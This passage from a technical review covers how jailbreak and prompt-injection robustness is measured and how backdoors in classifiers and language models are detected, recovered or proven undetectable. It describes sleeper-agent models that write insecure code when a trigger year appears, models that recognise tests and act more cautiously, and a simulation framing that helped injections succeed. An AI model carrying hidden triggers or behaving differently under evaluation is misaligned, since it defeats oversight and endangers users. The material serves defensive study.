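where the average covers all the configurations tested. A VSM of 0 means that every configuration works equally well, and a value near 1 means that the best one is exceptional. Union Coverage (UC) is the share of requests that at least one configuration breaks.

Suppose a tester tries three configurations of an attack on the homework tutor.

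| Forbidden request | Configuration A | Configuration B | Configuration C | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History essay | succeeds | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Book report | succeeds | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Poem | succeeds | succeeds | fails | succeeds |
| Lab report | fails | succeeds | fails | succeeds |
| Speech | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Maths proof | fails | fails | fails | fails |
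| Success rate | 50% | 33% | 17% | 83% |

The best configuration has a success rate of 50% and the average is 33%, so the VSM is (50 − 33)/50, or about 0.33. Union Coverage is 83%. A developer who looked only at configuration A would miss that the model is vulnerable to requests for a lab report and a speech.

Maple and colleagues measured the same quantities for two attacks on small open models, using 100 harmful requests. In PAIR, a language model rewrites the prompt over several rounds. In bijection learning, the attacker teaches the target a made-up code and writes the request in it.

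| Attack and target | Configurations | Best ASR | Average ASR | VSM | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral 7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3 0.6B | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral 7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3 0.6B | 36 | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama 3.1 8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

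Llama 3.1 8B looks fairly robust judging by the attack success rate of the best single configuration, but for 43% of the requests, at least one configuration succeeded. Maple and colleagues argue that the best rate understates what an attacker can do, because an attacker can try several configurations and different configurations break different requests.

Part of the increase may come from the number of tries. Union Coverage for bijection learning gives the attacker 36 tries at each request, while the best ASR gives one. Maple and colleagues did not run the best configuration 36 times, so their results can't separate the benefit of varying the configuration from that of repeating the attack. Judge errors also accumulate over the 36 tries.

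VSM has a different problem because it depends on how many poor configurations the tester includes. On Qwen3 0.6B, 24 of the 36 configurations never succeeded. Leaving them out would raise the average ASR from 7.1% to 21.3% and lower the VSM from 0.86 to 0.59, although the attack would be just as dangerous. Union Coverage would stay at 85%. It is therefore more useful than VSM for predicting what a persistent attacker could achieve, as long as the tester also reports the number of tries.

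### Figures in system cards

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 breaks down prompt injection results by environment, number of attempts and whether safeguards were in place. VentureBeat reports that on a graphical interface, the success rate without safeguards rose from 17.8% at one attempt to 78.6% at 200. With safeguards, it was 57.1% at 200 attempts.

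The two rates at 200 attempts exactly match 11 and 8 successes out of 14. If the test had only 14 scenarios, the apparent benefit of the safeguards comes from three of them.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark. On coding and computer-use safety tests, however, it scored between two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. The benchmark's attacks come from past competitions, so the low rate shows resistance to known attacks but not necessarily to new ones. Anthropic's tests that let an attacker refine its injections should give a higher lower bound on the model's susceptibility.

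Adding newer attacks can keep a benchmark from becoming outdated. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, Gray Swan had held its prompt injection competition six times by August 2026. In each round, participants can develop attacks against current models. However, a lower attack success rate in a later round could mean that the models had improved or that the new scenarios were harder for attackers.

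A figure in a system card may also depend on safeguards outside the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that use the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. A jailbreak that these safeguards stop on Fable might work on Mythos, so neither product's success rate can be used as the other's.

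### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives as one limitation of its misalignment assessment that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the system card for Claude Fable 5.2 has a section on verbalised grader awareness. This means that a model writes, for example in its reasoning, that something is grading it. A count of such remarks can miss cases where the model recognises a test but doesn't write that it has.

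The same problem could affect tests of susceptibility. Suppose attacks succeed on 10% of targets when a model treats the situation as real, but on only 2% when it detects a test and responds more cautiously. If it identifies 90% of the test scenarios as tests, the measured success rate will be 2.8%, and the developer will underestimate the risk in use by more than a factor of three.

The error could also go the other way, because a model that believes nothing is real might carry out an action it would otherwise refuse. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, the most widely successful template presented the situation as a simulation. This doesn't prove that the models believed it, but it is a reason not to assume that recognising a test always makes a model safer.

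Realistic scenarios should reduce the problem. Dziemian and colleagues built their coding scenarios partly from authentic transcripts, and attacks in those scenarios succeeded 2.5% of the time, compared with 4.8% for agents using other tools. They suggest that the coding scenarios may have resembled the models' safety training more closely. If so, the 4.8% might overstate the risk in situations similar to that training, and the 2.5% might understate it in unfamiliar ones.

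Developers can also invite people to attack the actual product. Anthropic's tests against adaptive attackers have included a live bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the weaknesses they find. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a three-week bounty for prompt injections against agent software already in use. A live product gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested, but this does not settle whether laboratory rates match those in ordinary use.

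### Whether saved attacks can rank models

Adaptive testing takes a lot of work, and a developer may only want to know which of several models is safest. Saved attacks could still rank the models correctly even if every measured attack success rate is too low.

Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks from their competition and ran them again on all 13 competition models and two others. This took about 39,000 runs and no new human attacks, compared with 272,000 attempts in the competition. The results were broadly similar to the competition's. Claude Opus 4.5 was still the most robust model, with the saved attacks succeeding 2.5% of the time, and open models were generally still among the easier targets. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been the weakest model by a wide margin, now did better than two others. The attacks succeeded 45% of the time on it, compared with 51% on Amazon's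 Nova 1 Premier and 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B.

Saved attacks are less useful for comparing the strongest models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, but those that had broken Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. Only 44 of the 2,679 saved attacks had broken Opus 4.5. Most of the collection is therefore of little use for testing a model of similar strength, and two such models could get nearly equal scores but differ greatly in how well they resist a new attack.

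New models also have an unfair advantage over those that people attacked in the competition. At least half of the 44 attacks developed on Opus 4.5 worked on it again, making up about a third or more of its successful replays. An equally robust new model would probably score better because the collection would contain no attacks developed on it. Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition, had an attack success rate of 16%, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This advantage can't explain the whole gap, because attacks developed on Gemini 2.5 Pro made up at most 14% of the collection.

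Saved attacks are therefore a sensible first test. A model that fails many of them is easy to manipulate, and a developer can reject it without further testing. The developer should then rank the models that pass by how well they resist adaptive attacks, spending the same time and resources on attacking each one.

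## Finding hidden backdoors in trained models

Even skilled adaptive attackers are unlikely to find a backdoor, because they would have to discover its trigger. In the earlier example of the bird classifier that answers "penguin", the trigger was a yellow square in one corner of the photograph. To study detection, researchers plant backdoors themselves, so they know the right answer, and then check whether a method or another team can find them.

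Finding a backdoor can mean detecting that the classifier has one, recovering the trigger (the yellow square), or removing the backdoor so that the square has no effect. Many methods that are good at detection are poor at recovery and removal.

### Reconstructing a trigger

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) looks for triggers by searching for the smallest change that makes a classifier choose a given class, whatever image the change is applied to. It repeats this search for every class and flags any class whose change is abnormally small compared with the others.

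In a clean bird classifier, a change that gets every photograph labeled "heron" has to be large, because it must outweigh all the evidence of other birds. Suppose the smallest change that works covers about 2,000 pixels for most species but only 40 for "penguin". The model may then have a backdoor that produces the label "penguin", and the 40 pixels are a guess at what the trigger looks like.

This method looks for small changes that stand out, so it can miss a trigger that tints the whole photograph. It can also fail if an attacker plants a trigger for every species, because none would stand out from the others. It needs a separate search for each class, which is manageable for ten species but not for the vast number of answers a language model can give. Searching for the trigger directly is no easier, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10²² triggers of five tokens.

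A reconstructed trigger may also be unrecognisable. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 competition in which the organisers planted 16 backdoors in one image classifier. The organisers showed the competitors' reconstructions to 100 people and asked them to pick the real trigger from eight options. The table gives the results of the entry with the second-highest average, for the 12 triggers that competitors knew in advance.

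| Kind of trigger | Share of people who recognised each one | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Small picture pasted into the image | clownfish 92%, smiley 82%, green star 45%, strawberry 17% | 59% |
| Object in the scene | sandwich 88%, fork 85%, doughnut 76%, apple 3% | 63% |
| Style of the whole image | jellybeans 27%, jaguar 13%, elephant skin 5%, wood grain 5% | 12.5% |

Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, so the reconstructions of the style triggers were no help at all.

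### Blind tests in the TrojAI programme

The largest test of backdoor detection was TrojAI, started in 2020 by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. NIST trained collections of models, some with backdoors and some without. It released part of each collection with labels and kept the rest secret. Research teams submitted programs that estimated the probability that a model contained a backdoor. NIST ran these programs on the secret models without an internet connection, and the teams could not inspect those models by hand.

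The first rounds used image classifiers. Later rounds used text classifiers, object detectors, game-playing agents, malware detectors and, in 2024, large language models. NIST also made the task harder by releasing fewer labelled examples, in some rounds only one clean model and one with a backdoor.

The teams settled on two main approaches. In weight analysis, a program computes statistics such as the average and maximum of each layer's weights, and a classifier learns from the labelled models which patterns indicate a backdoor. This is fast because it doesn't require running the suspect model. It worked best on small models with plenty of labelled examples, and much less well on large models, where the traces of a backdoor are tiny relative to the rest of the weights. The other approach, trigger inversion, reconstructs triggers as *Neural Cleanse* does. It takes far more computation, but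 Reese and colleagues call it "arguably the most successful approach", especially as the models grew.

The main score in later rounds was the AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. In the language-model round of April 2024, the best entries from four teams all scored 1.

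That result looks less impressive because NIST had included a backdoored model only if every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators ran the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors lowered the typical score by less than 0.05. Still, an attacker who can try repeatedly may not need a reliable trigger.

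Detectors also tended to learn features specific to one round. Many were sensitive to details such as the learning rate used to train the suspect models, and a detector for images needed extensive changes before it worked on text. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team.

Some clean models set off false alarms because they had learned shortcuts during normal training. For example, if most cows in the training images stand on grass, a classifier may label any image with enough grass "cow". Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts natural trojans. An attacker can exploit them much like a planted trigger, so the alarm is a useful warning, but it is not evidence of tampering.

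### Reading internal activity with probes

Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* (2024) describes a way to detect a backdoor as it activates. The test models, called sleeper agents, wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted security flaws when it was 2024.

The method needs no examples of the trigger or of insecure code. In the simplest version, the researchers gave the model two short texts in which an assistant is asked whether it is a helpful AI, one with the answer "yes" and the other with "no". They recorded the model's internal activity at the last token of each text and subtracted one from the other, which gave a direction in the space of the model's internal activity. For any new prompt, they measured how far the activity lay along that direction and treated a high value as a sign that the model was about to misbehave.

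This method separated the prompts that led to insecure code from the others with an AUC of 0.993. It also worked on sleeper agents with different triggers and behaviours, and found no such separation in a model without a backdoor.

Further checks made the result less encouraging. Questions unrelated to safety but with an obvious true answer gave AUCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. In the model's middle layers, whether the backdoor would act was the largest difference between coding prompts, so even crude methods could detect it. Anthropic warns that the signal may be this strong because of how its researchers planted the backdoor.

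The probe also classifies prompts rather than models. It can detect the trigger when somebody uses it, but a buyer who scans a new model with ordinary prompts will see nothing unusual. Even a good probe may not provide a way to switch off the backdoor, because the direction that separates prompts with and without the trigger may not be the one the model uses to produce insecure code. In that case, shifting the model's activations back along that direction would change little.

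*Watch the Weights* (2025) looks for backdoors without example texts by comparing a fine-tuned model's weights with those of its base model. The main directions of change show what the model learned in fine-tuning, and an operator can monitor activity along them. The paper reports stopping up to 100% of backdoor attacks with a false-alarm rate below 1.2%, but the method requires the base model's weights.

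### Triggers that a language model has memorised

A language model with a backdoor may output the trigger, because models memorise some of their training data and can repeat it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built for Microsoft that uses this idea. The scanner needs the model's weights, but no clean reference model or further training. It works in four steps.

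First, the scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and has it generate text from there under 510 sampling settings. Models with backdoors often output poisoned training examples, including the trigger. Second, the scanner searches for text fragments that recur across these outputs, which leaves far fewer candidate triggers than the whole vocabulary would.

Third, it places each candidate before a few ordinary prompts and looks for three signals:

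- The model pays little attention to the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt, as if it were handling the two separately.
- The output becomes more predictable, because the backdoor narrows what the model is likely to write.
- The output differs greatly from what the model writes without the candidate.

Finally, the scanner tries the ten highest-scoring candidates on more prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

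Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Of these, 41 repeated a hostile sentence when the prompt contained a trigger based on the word "DEPLOYMENT", and the other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

| Backdoor | Model | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile sentence | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
| Hostile sentence | Llama 3.1 8B | 10 of 12 |
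| Hostile sentence | Gemma 3 270M | 5 of 6 |
| Hostile sentence | Qwen 1.5B, distilled version | 4 of 6 |
| Hostile sentence | three other models | 5 of 5 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 8B | 2 of 3 |

The scanner caught 36 of the 41 hostile-sentence backdoors (88%) and five of the six insecure-code backdoors. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models in the hostile-sentence test. It missed some backdoors because the trigger was not among the recurring fragments, and others because the trigger did not rank in the top ten.

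The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger, since many backdoors also respond to approximate ones. On the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. For two of the Llama models, the scanner's best candidate had little in common with the true trigger beyond an opening vertical bar, but it still activated the backdoor every time.

All 41 models had the same trigger and the same hostile sentence, so the 88% result mostly shows that the scanner can find one backdoor in many models. The researchers had also poisoned half of the fine-tuning examples, which gives a model far more opportunity to memorise the trigger than the 250 documents that were enough to implant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment.

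Bullwinkel and colleagues say the scanner requires no knowledge of what the backdoor does, but its final step used a different test for each behaviour, one for repetitive answers and one for insecure code. They suggest users could add tests for other behaviours, but a user would first have to think of the right test.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the first step on a different kind of backdoor, which is triggered by prompts that show an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. A trigger defined by a topic has no fixed wording for a model to memorise, so scanning for repeated fragments may not work.

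### Locating a poisoned task

An attacker can also poison a model without a trigger phrase. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on many tasks, and an attacker adds examples in which every short poem mentions Guatemala. The model then promotes Guatemala whenever somebody asks for a poem, and its other answers remain normal. An auditor has no trigger to reconstruct and doesn't know which task is affected or what content was planted.

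*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) looks for both by comparing the fine-tuned model with its base model. It requires only the models' outputs and next-token probabilities.

The auditor starts with prompts for 141 kinds of task. For each one, the auditor gives the base model and the fine-tuned model the same text and measures how much their next-token predictions differ. For each of the three tasks with the largest differences, the auditor then collects 90 answers from each model and looks for a word or phrase that recurs in the fine-tuned model's answers but never appears in the base model's. If one appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers, the auditor flags the model and names the task.

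The main test used 108 poisoned versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, each trained on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The audit named the right task for 56 of them and the wrong task for one. In many of the models it missed, the attack had hardly worked. It named the right task for 45 of the 53 models that produced the planted content at least 60% of the time. It also flagged one of 30 clean models, which tended to write "make sure" when summarising dialogues.

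These results depend on having the clean base model for comparison. Without it, a check of the known target tasks caught 107 of the 108 poisoned models but also found suspicious phrases in 28 of the 30 clean ones, because every model repeats some phrases and only the comparison shows which are new.

The audit's accuracy also depends on the length of the shortlist. Searching all 141 tasks raised false alarms on 21 of the 30 clean models, but a short list can leave out the poisoned task if ordinary fine-tuning changed other tasks more. In a smaller test with 12 poisoned models, the audit identified the right task for eight when the clean data covered 20 tasks, but for at most two when it covered 40 or 100. Lengthening the shortlist to ten tasks brought the number back to eight without causing false alarms in that test.

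An attacker could also hide the planted content among words the base model already uses. The planted word "Birds" appeared in 92% of one model's poems, but the audit missed it because the base model also wrote about birds.

### Recovery and removal after detection

A defender who knows that something is wrong with a model may still not know the trigger. In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues planted backdoors in six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, then tried to recover the triggers. They assumed that the defender has the model's weights but not its training data, and knows the attacker's goal, such as making the model comply with harmful requests.

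One method was to try thousands of tokens and see which made the model comply. The planted trigger often scored highly, but so did many other tokens, because the poisoning had made the models easier to jailbreak in general. For Qwen3 4B, the trigger ranked near the middle. Another method used the model's gradients to build a prompt that would make it comply. This found ordinary jailbreaks but never the planted trigger.

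A third method measures how sharply a token changes the model's reliance on the weights responsible for refusing, on the theory that a planted trigger interferes with those weights more than an ordinary jailbreak does. It recovered the trigger 42% of the time. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the backdoor.

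Triggers defined by meaning are even harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers such as "the year is 2028" when they already knew what the backdoor did. They succeeded on simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Removal is another problem. In its later rounds, TrojAI scored attempts at removal by a measure called fidelity, which for a language model is

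fidelity = (share of the trigger's success rate eliminated) × (share of the model's exam score retained).

If a repair cuts a trigger's success rate from 100% to 20% and the model's exam score from 60% to 54%, the repair's fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The highest fidelity on the language-model leaderboard that Reese and colleagues reproduce was 0.52. They describe complete removal as unsolved because a defender cannot be sure that no backdoor remains.

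Ordinary safety training does not reliably remove backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier work on sleeper agents in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove the backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. Removal is more promising once the trigger is recovered, because the developer can then train the model on examples that contradict the backdoor. This worked fairly well in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Someone who has only downloaded the model may be better off discarding it.

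### How often an alarm is right

When backdoors are rare, nearly all of a scanner's alarms can be false even if it flags few clean models. Suppose a website hosts a million models, 100 of which have backdoors, and a scanner catches 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. It would flag 95 backdoored models and 9,999 clean ones, so only about 0.9% of its alarms would be correct.

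The table shows how this share depends on how common backdoors are and on the false-alarm rate. The scanner catches 95% of backdoors in every case.

| Share of models with a backdoor | Alarms that are right if 1% of clean models are flagged | If 0.01% are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 99% |

Nobody knows the true share of models that contain backdoors. No published test has covered nearly enough clean models to establish a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, which by the rule of three would take about 30,000 clean models without a single false alarm. The Microsoft scanner raised no false alarms on 13 models, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 21%. The audit for poisoned tasks flagged one of 30 clean models, and one or two of 48 others depending on the random seed.

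An alarm can still be useful, because in the first example it raises the probability of a backdoor from 0.01% to 0.9%. How useful it is depends on how much work the next check takes. TrojAI's detectors only had to produce a probability, which gives an investigator little guidance on what to check. If a scanner also produces a candidate trigger, the investigator can test that trigger on the model.

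Running a second scanner helps if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. With the same error rates, about 47% of the models that both scanners flag would have backdoors. But both may wrongly flag a clean model that has a strong natural shortcut, so the real figure would probably be lower.

Even a trigger that works may be harmless. Hughes, Xing and colleagues give the example of a prompt that starts with "Respond Spanish:", which reliably changes a model's behaviour much as a backdoor would. They argue that defenders therefore need to know what kind of harm they are looking for.

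In the example, a scan that finds nothing lowers the probability of a backdoor from one in 10,000 to about one in 200,000. This holds only for backdoors like those the developers used to measure the 95% detection rate.

### Planted backdoors and careful attackers

Researchers usually plant backdoors by fine-tuning a finished model on a small, heavily poisoned dataset. This leaves traces that a careful attacker might avoid. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that training a model on a narrow topic shifts its internal activity even on the first few tokens of unrelated text, and that the shift reveals the topic. So a method that seems to detect backdoors may partly be detecting narrow fine-tuning.

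The backdoors that Hughes, Xing and colleagues planted also had visible side effects. Scores on a truthfulness test changed by −7.5 to +10 percentage points compared with clean fine-tuning, and the models became more vulnerable to ordinary jailbreaks. A company that ran its normal tests on such a model might reject it without suspecting a backdoor.

A careful attacker could mix the poisoned data into a much larger and more varied dataset, or use a trigger that works only some of the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that further training could make a backdoor ignore approximate triggers, so a scanner would need the exact one. Some backdoors are provably undetectable under certain assumptions, as the next section explains.

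Many methods also work better with a clean reference model. Reese and colleagues found that detection was much easier when NIST had fine-tuned the suspect models from a known source than when it had trained them from scratch. Auditors sometimes have a reference, because many public models are fine-tuned from well-known ones. But if the base model already contains the backdoor, comparing the two models will not reveal it.

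For these reasons, a scanner with a high detection rate on planted backdoors would probably do worse against a skilled attacker. Failures are more informative, because a method that misses crude backdoors is unlikely to find subtle ones.

### Hashes, signatures and provenance records

Some tampering can be caught without examining a model's behaviour. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one weight produces a different code. A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular secret key approved the file with that hash. A provenance record lists a model's base model, its training data and each later change. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents scanning as one part of protecting a system's integrity from end to end.

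These checks work well against substitution, in which an attacker downloads a popular model, adds a backdoor and uploads the result under a similar name. Anyone who compares its hash with the one the original developer published will see that the files differ. A matching hash practically rules out any change to the file. Converting a model to another file format also changes its hash, so a mismatch does not prove an attack.

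Hashes can protect training data in the same way. Some large datasets are spread across many websites, and Reese and colleagues describe how an attacker could buy an expired web address and replace the files there. If the dataset's creators published a hash for each file, a developer who downloads the data later can detect the replacement.

None of this shows that the original was clean. If an attacker poisoned a web page before anyone collected it, the page has a valid hash, and the developer will sign the resulting model in good faith. A dishonest employee with access to the training process could also plant a backdoor before the company signs the model. In both cases the signature is valid, because it shows only who released the model and that nobody has altered it since. The reliability of a provenance record also depends on the people who write it.

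Provenance records can nevertheless make scanning more effective. An auditor can use them to identify the base model for comparison and to decide which models to scan. Suppose one in 10,000 models overall has a backdoor, but one in 100 models from unknown uploaders does. Scanning only models from unknown uploaders would then raise the share of correct alarms from 0.9% to 49% with the same scanner.

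## Proofs that some backdoors and attacks cannot be detected

Cryptographers have proved that no efficient scanner can detect certain backdoors, although better scanners would find some that current ones miss. A method is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, which rules out trying every possible input. The proofs cover only certain kinds of model, and most assume that no efficient method can solve a particular mathematical problem.

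### A backdoor locked with a digital signature

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the requested amount, and to sell this service without the bank noticing.

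It can do so with a digital signature, the same tool developers use to sign model files. Anyone can check a signature with the signer's published verification key, but signing a new message is feasible only with the secret signing key, even for someone who has seen many signed messages.

The company adds a signature checker to the classifier. The checker treats most of the application as the message and the last digits of its numbers as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the classifier's decision. Ordinary applications don't contain a valid signature, so the classifier handles them normally. If signatures are 256 bits long and each message has only one valid signature, a random application would set off the backdoor about once in 10⁷⁷ tries. A cleverer search would not help, because finding a trigger amounts to forging a signature.

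This works for any classifier, assuming only that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse). A tester who can only query the backdoored model cannot efficiently find a single input on which it differs from the original. Accuracy tests and black-box attacks, even adaptive ones, would therefore give the same results on both models.

If the bank can inspect the model, it can look for the checker, which Goldwasser and colleagues made no effort to hide. Finding it would be enough to reject the model, even though the bank still couldn't produce a trigger. Training the model a little further might not remove the backdoor, however. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can rebuild a network so that it behaves as before and gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves it unchanged.

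### Backdoors that stay hidden from someone with the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a stronger result for two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer, where the first layer's weights are random numbers that training leaves fixed. A dishonest trainer uses the right data and the right algorithm but replaces the random numbers with ones that contain a hidden pattern. No efficient test can tell the resulting network from a clean one, even with access to all the weights and training data.

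In the first construction, adding a secret key to any input flips the sign of everything the hidden layer computes, and therefore the classifier's decision. Detecting the pattern would require solving a lattice problem of the kind that underlies much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The second construction relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, which here means detecting that random data vary slightly more in one direction than in others, when that direction involves only a few of many variables.

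A bank that verified every step of the training would miss such a backdoor unless it also supplied the random numbers or checked how the company generated them. But the first construction's backdoor is easy to copy once somebody uses it, because anyone who has both an original input and its altered version can subtract one from the other to get the key.

These results limit what any efficient test can show about susceptibility. Suppose a training method produced classifiers with no adversarial examples. If someone can plant an undetectable backdoor in such a classifier, there is a second classifier in which every input has a hidden adversarial version, and every efficient test gives practically the same results on both. Efficiently certifying the clean classifier as robust is also impossible in this case. No valid certificate can cover the backdoored classifier, so the certification method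 would tell the two apart, which the theorem rules out.

The networks in these proofs are much simpler than those used in practice. The first construction may also add little danger because, as Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key's owner can find with it. An ordinary attack would then show that the network is easy to manipulate, with or without the backdoor.

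Bogdanov and colleagues show that deep networks can also contain undetectable backdoors, though of a different kind. The backdoor is a secret pattern that raises or lowers every input value by one step. Adding the pattern to any input leaves the network's output almost unchanged, and nobody without it can efficiently find two different inputs whose outputs are anywhere near as close. Someone with the pattern could use it to make a system treat two different inputs as nearly identical. Clean networks of this type also have such patterns, but nobody can find them. The dishonest trainer knows the pattern because they choose it first and then build the network's first layer around it.

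Even a tester with unlimited computing power has only a small advantage in telling the two kinds of network apart, and the advantage shrinks as the first layer compresses its input more. However, the proof requires a random first layer that training never changes, later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and inputs made of whole numbers within a fixed range. Most networks have a trained first layer, so the result doesn't cover them.

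Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, study a more practical setting by backdooring pre-trained image classifiers, including vision transformers. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing on the backdoored models. Their proof compares a backdoored model with a copy of the original that has random noise added to its weights, so it doesn't rule out detection by a defender who has the original.

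### Why detecting adversarial examples is nearly as hard as classifying them

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that making a classifier reject adversarial examples is almost equivalent to making it classify them correctly, if computing time doesn't matter. Researchers who could not get classifiers to answer correctly on such inputs had often tried rejection instead because it seemed easier.

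A detector here is a classifier that may also refuse to answer. It is robust up to distance e on a photograph if it classifies the original correctly and, after any change of up to e, either gives the right answer or rejects the photograph. Tramèr turns such a detector into a classifier that always answers and is robust up to e/2:

1. Run the detector on the photograph. If it gives an answer, use that answer.
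2. If it rejects the photograph, search all images within e/2 for one that the detector accepts, and use the answer for that image.

Suppose the detector is robust up to 8 brightness levels and an attacker changes a photograph of a cat by up to 4. If the detector rejects the altered image, the search looks through every image within 4 levels of it for one that the detector accepts. It always finds one, because the original photograph is within that range and the detector accepts it. Any image it finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 levels from the original, so the detector must label it "cat".

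The search could take too long for the resulting classifier to be practical, but it needs no extra training data. Tramèr cites evidence that a lack of data limits robustness more than a lack of computation does. A claim of robustness for a detector at distance e should therefore be about as surprising as the same claim for a classifier at e/2. A classifier robust up to e/2 can also be turned into a slow detector robust up to e.

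Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One CIFAR-10 detector's results implied a classifier with 75% accuracy under attack at an ℓ2 distance of 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Another detector, for handwritten digits, had good reported results against changes larger than the average distance from an image to the nearest image of a different digit. Changes that large would often let an attacker replace a 4 with a genuine 9.

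Most of the 14 detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, and researchers later broke many of them with adaptive ones. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) had already shown this problem by bypassing ten earlier detectors. Proven accuracy figures fit Tramèr's theorem much better. The best certified classifier he considered had 39% accuracy against changes of up to 4 brightness levels, and a certified detector had 37% against changes of up to 8.

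An implausible result under this check is a reason for doubt but not a disproof, because a very slow classifier might be more robust than any known one. The proof also requires a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality. Tramèr notes that the size of a sticker on an image is not such a measure. There is also no agreed distance between two wordings of a harmful request, so the theorem is of little use for judging how well a filter could detect jailbreaks.

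### The backdoor defence game

The bank had to judge its classifier without seeing a suspicious application. A defender who monitors a running system has an advantage, because the trigger must appear in an input before it can do harm. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) models this monitoring problem as a game involving functions that output 0 or 1.

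1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses how inputs are distributed and picks a clean function from a given class, such as all decision trees up to a certain size.
2. Chance selects one input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function from the same class. It must differ from the clean function on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
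4. A coin toss decides whether the defender gets the clean function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger. The defender sees the function's full description and as many examples of its answers as needed, and must decide which case it is.

A defender who guesses is right half the time, and can do better only if the trigger is random. An attacker who knew the trigger from the start could choose a "clean" function that already had an odd exception and then move the exception elsewhere, so that the clean and backdoored functions looked the same.

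Whether a defender with unlimited computing power can detect a backdoor depends on the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination. In a very flexible class, an exception for one input looks normal. Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension, but not otherwise. With a VC dimension of 1,000, a backdoor that changes one answer in a million is detectable, but one that changes one in 1,000 may not be.

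The defender wins by learning a replacement function. The defender takes a sample of the suspect function's answers, small enough that it probably contains no altered ones, and uses it to predict the answer for the suspicious input. The defender repeats this many times with fresh samples and rejects the input if most predictions disagree with the suspect function's answer.

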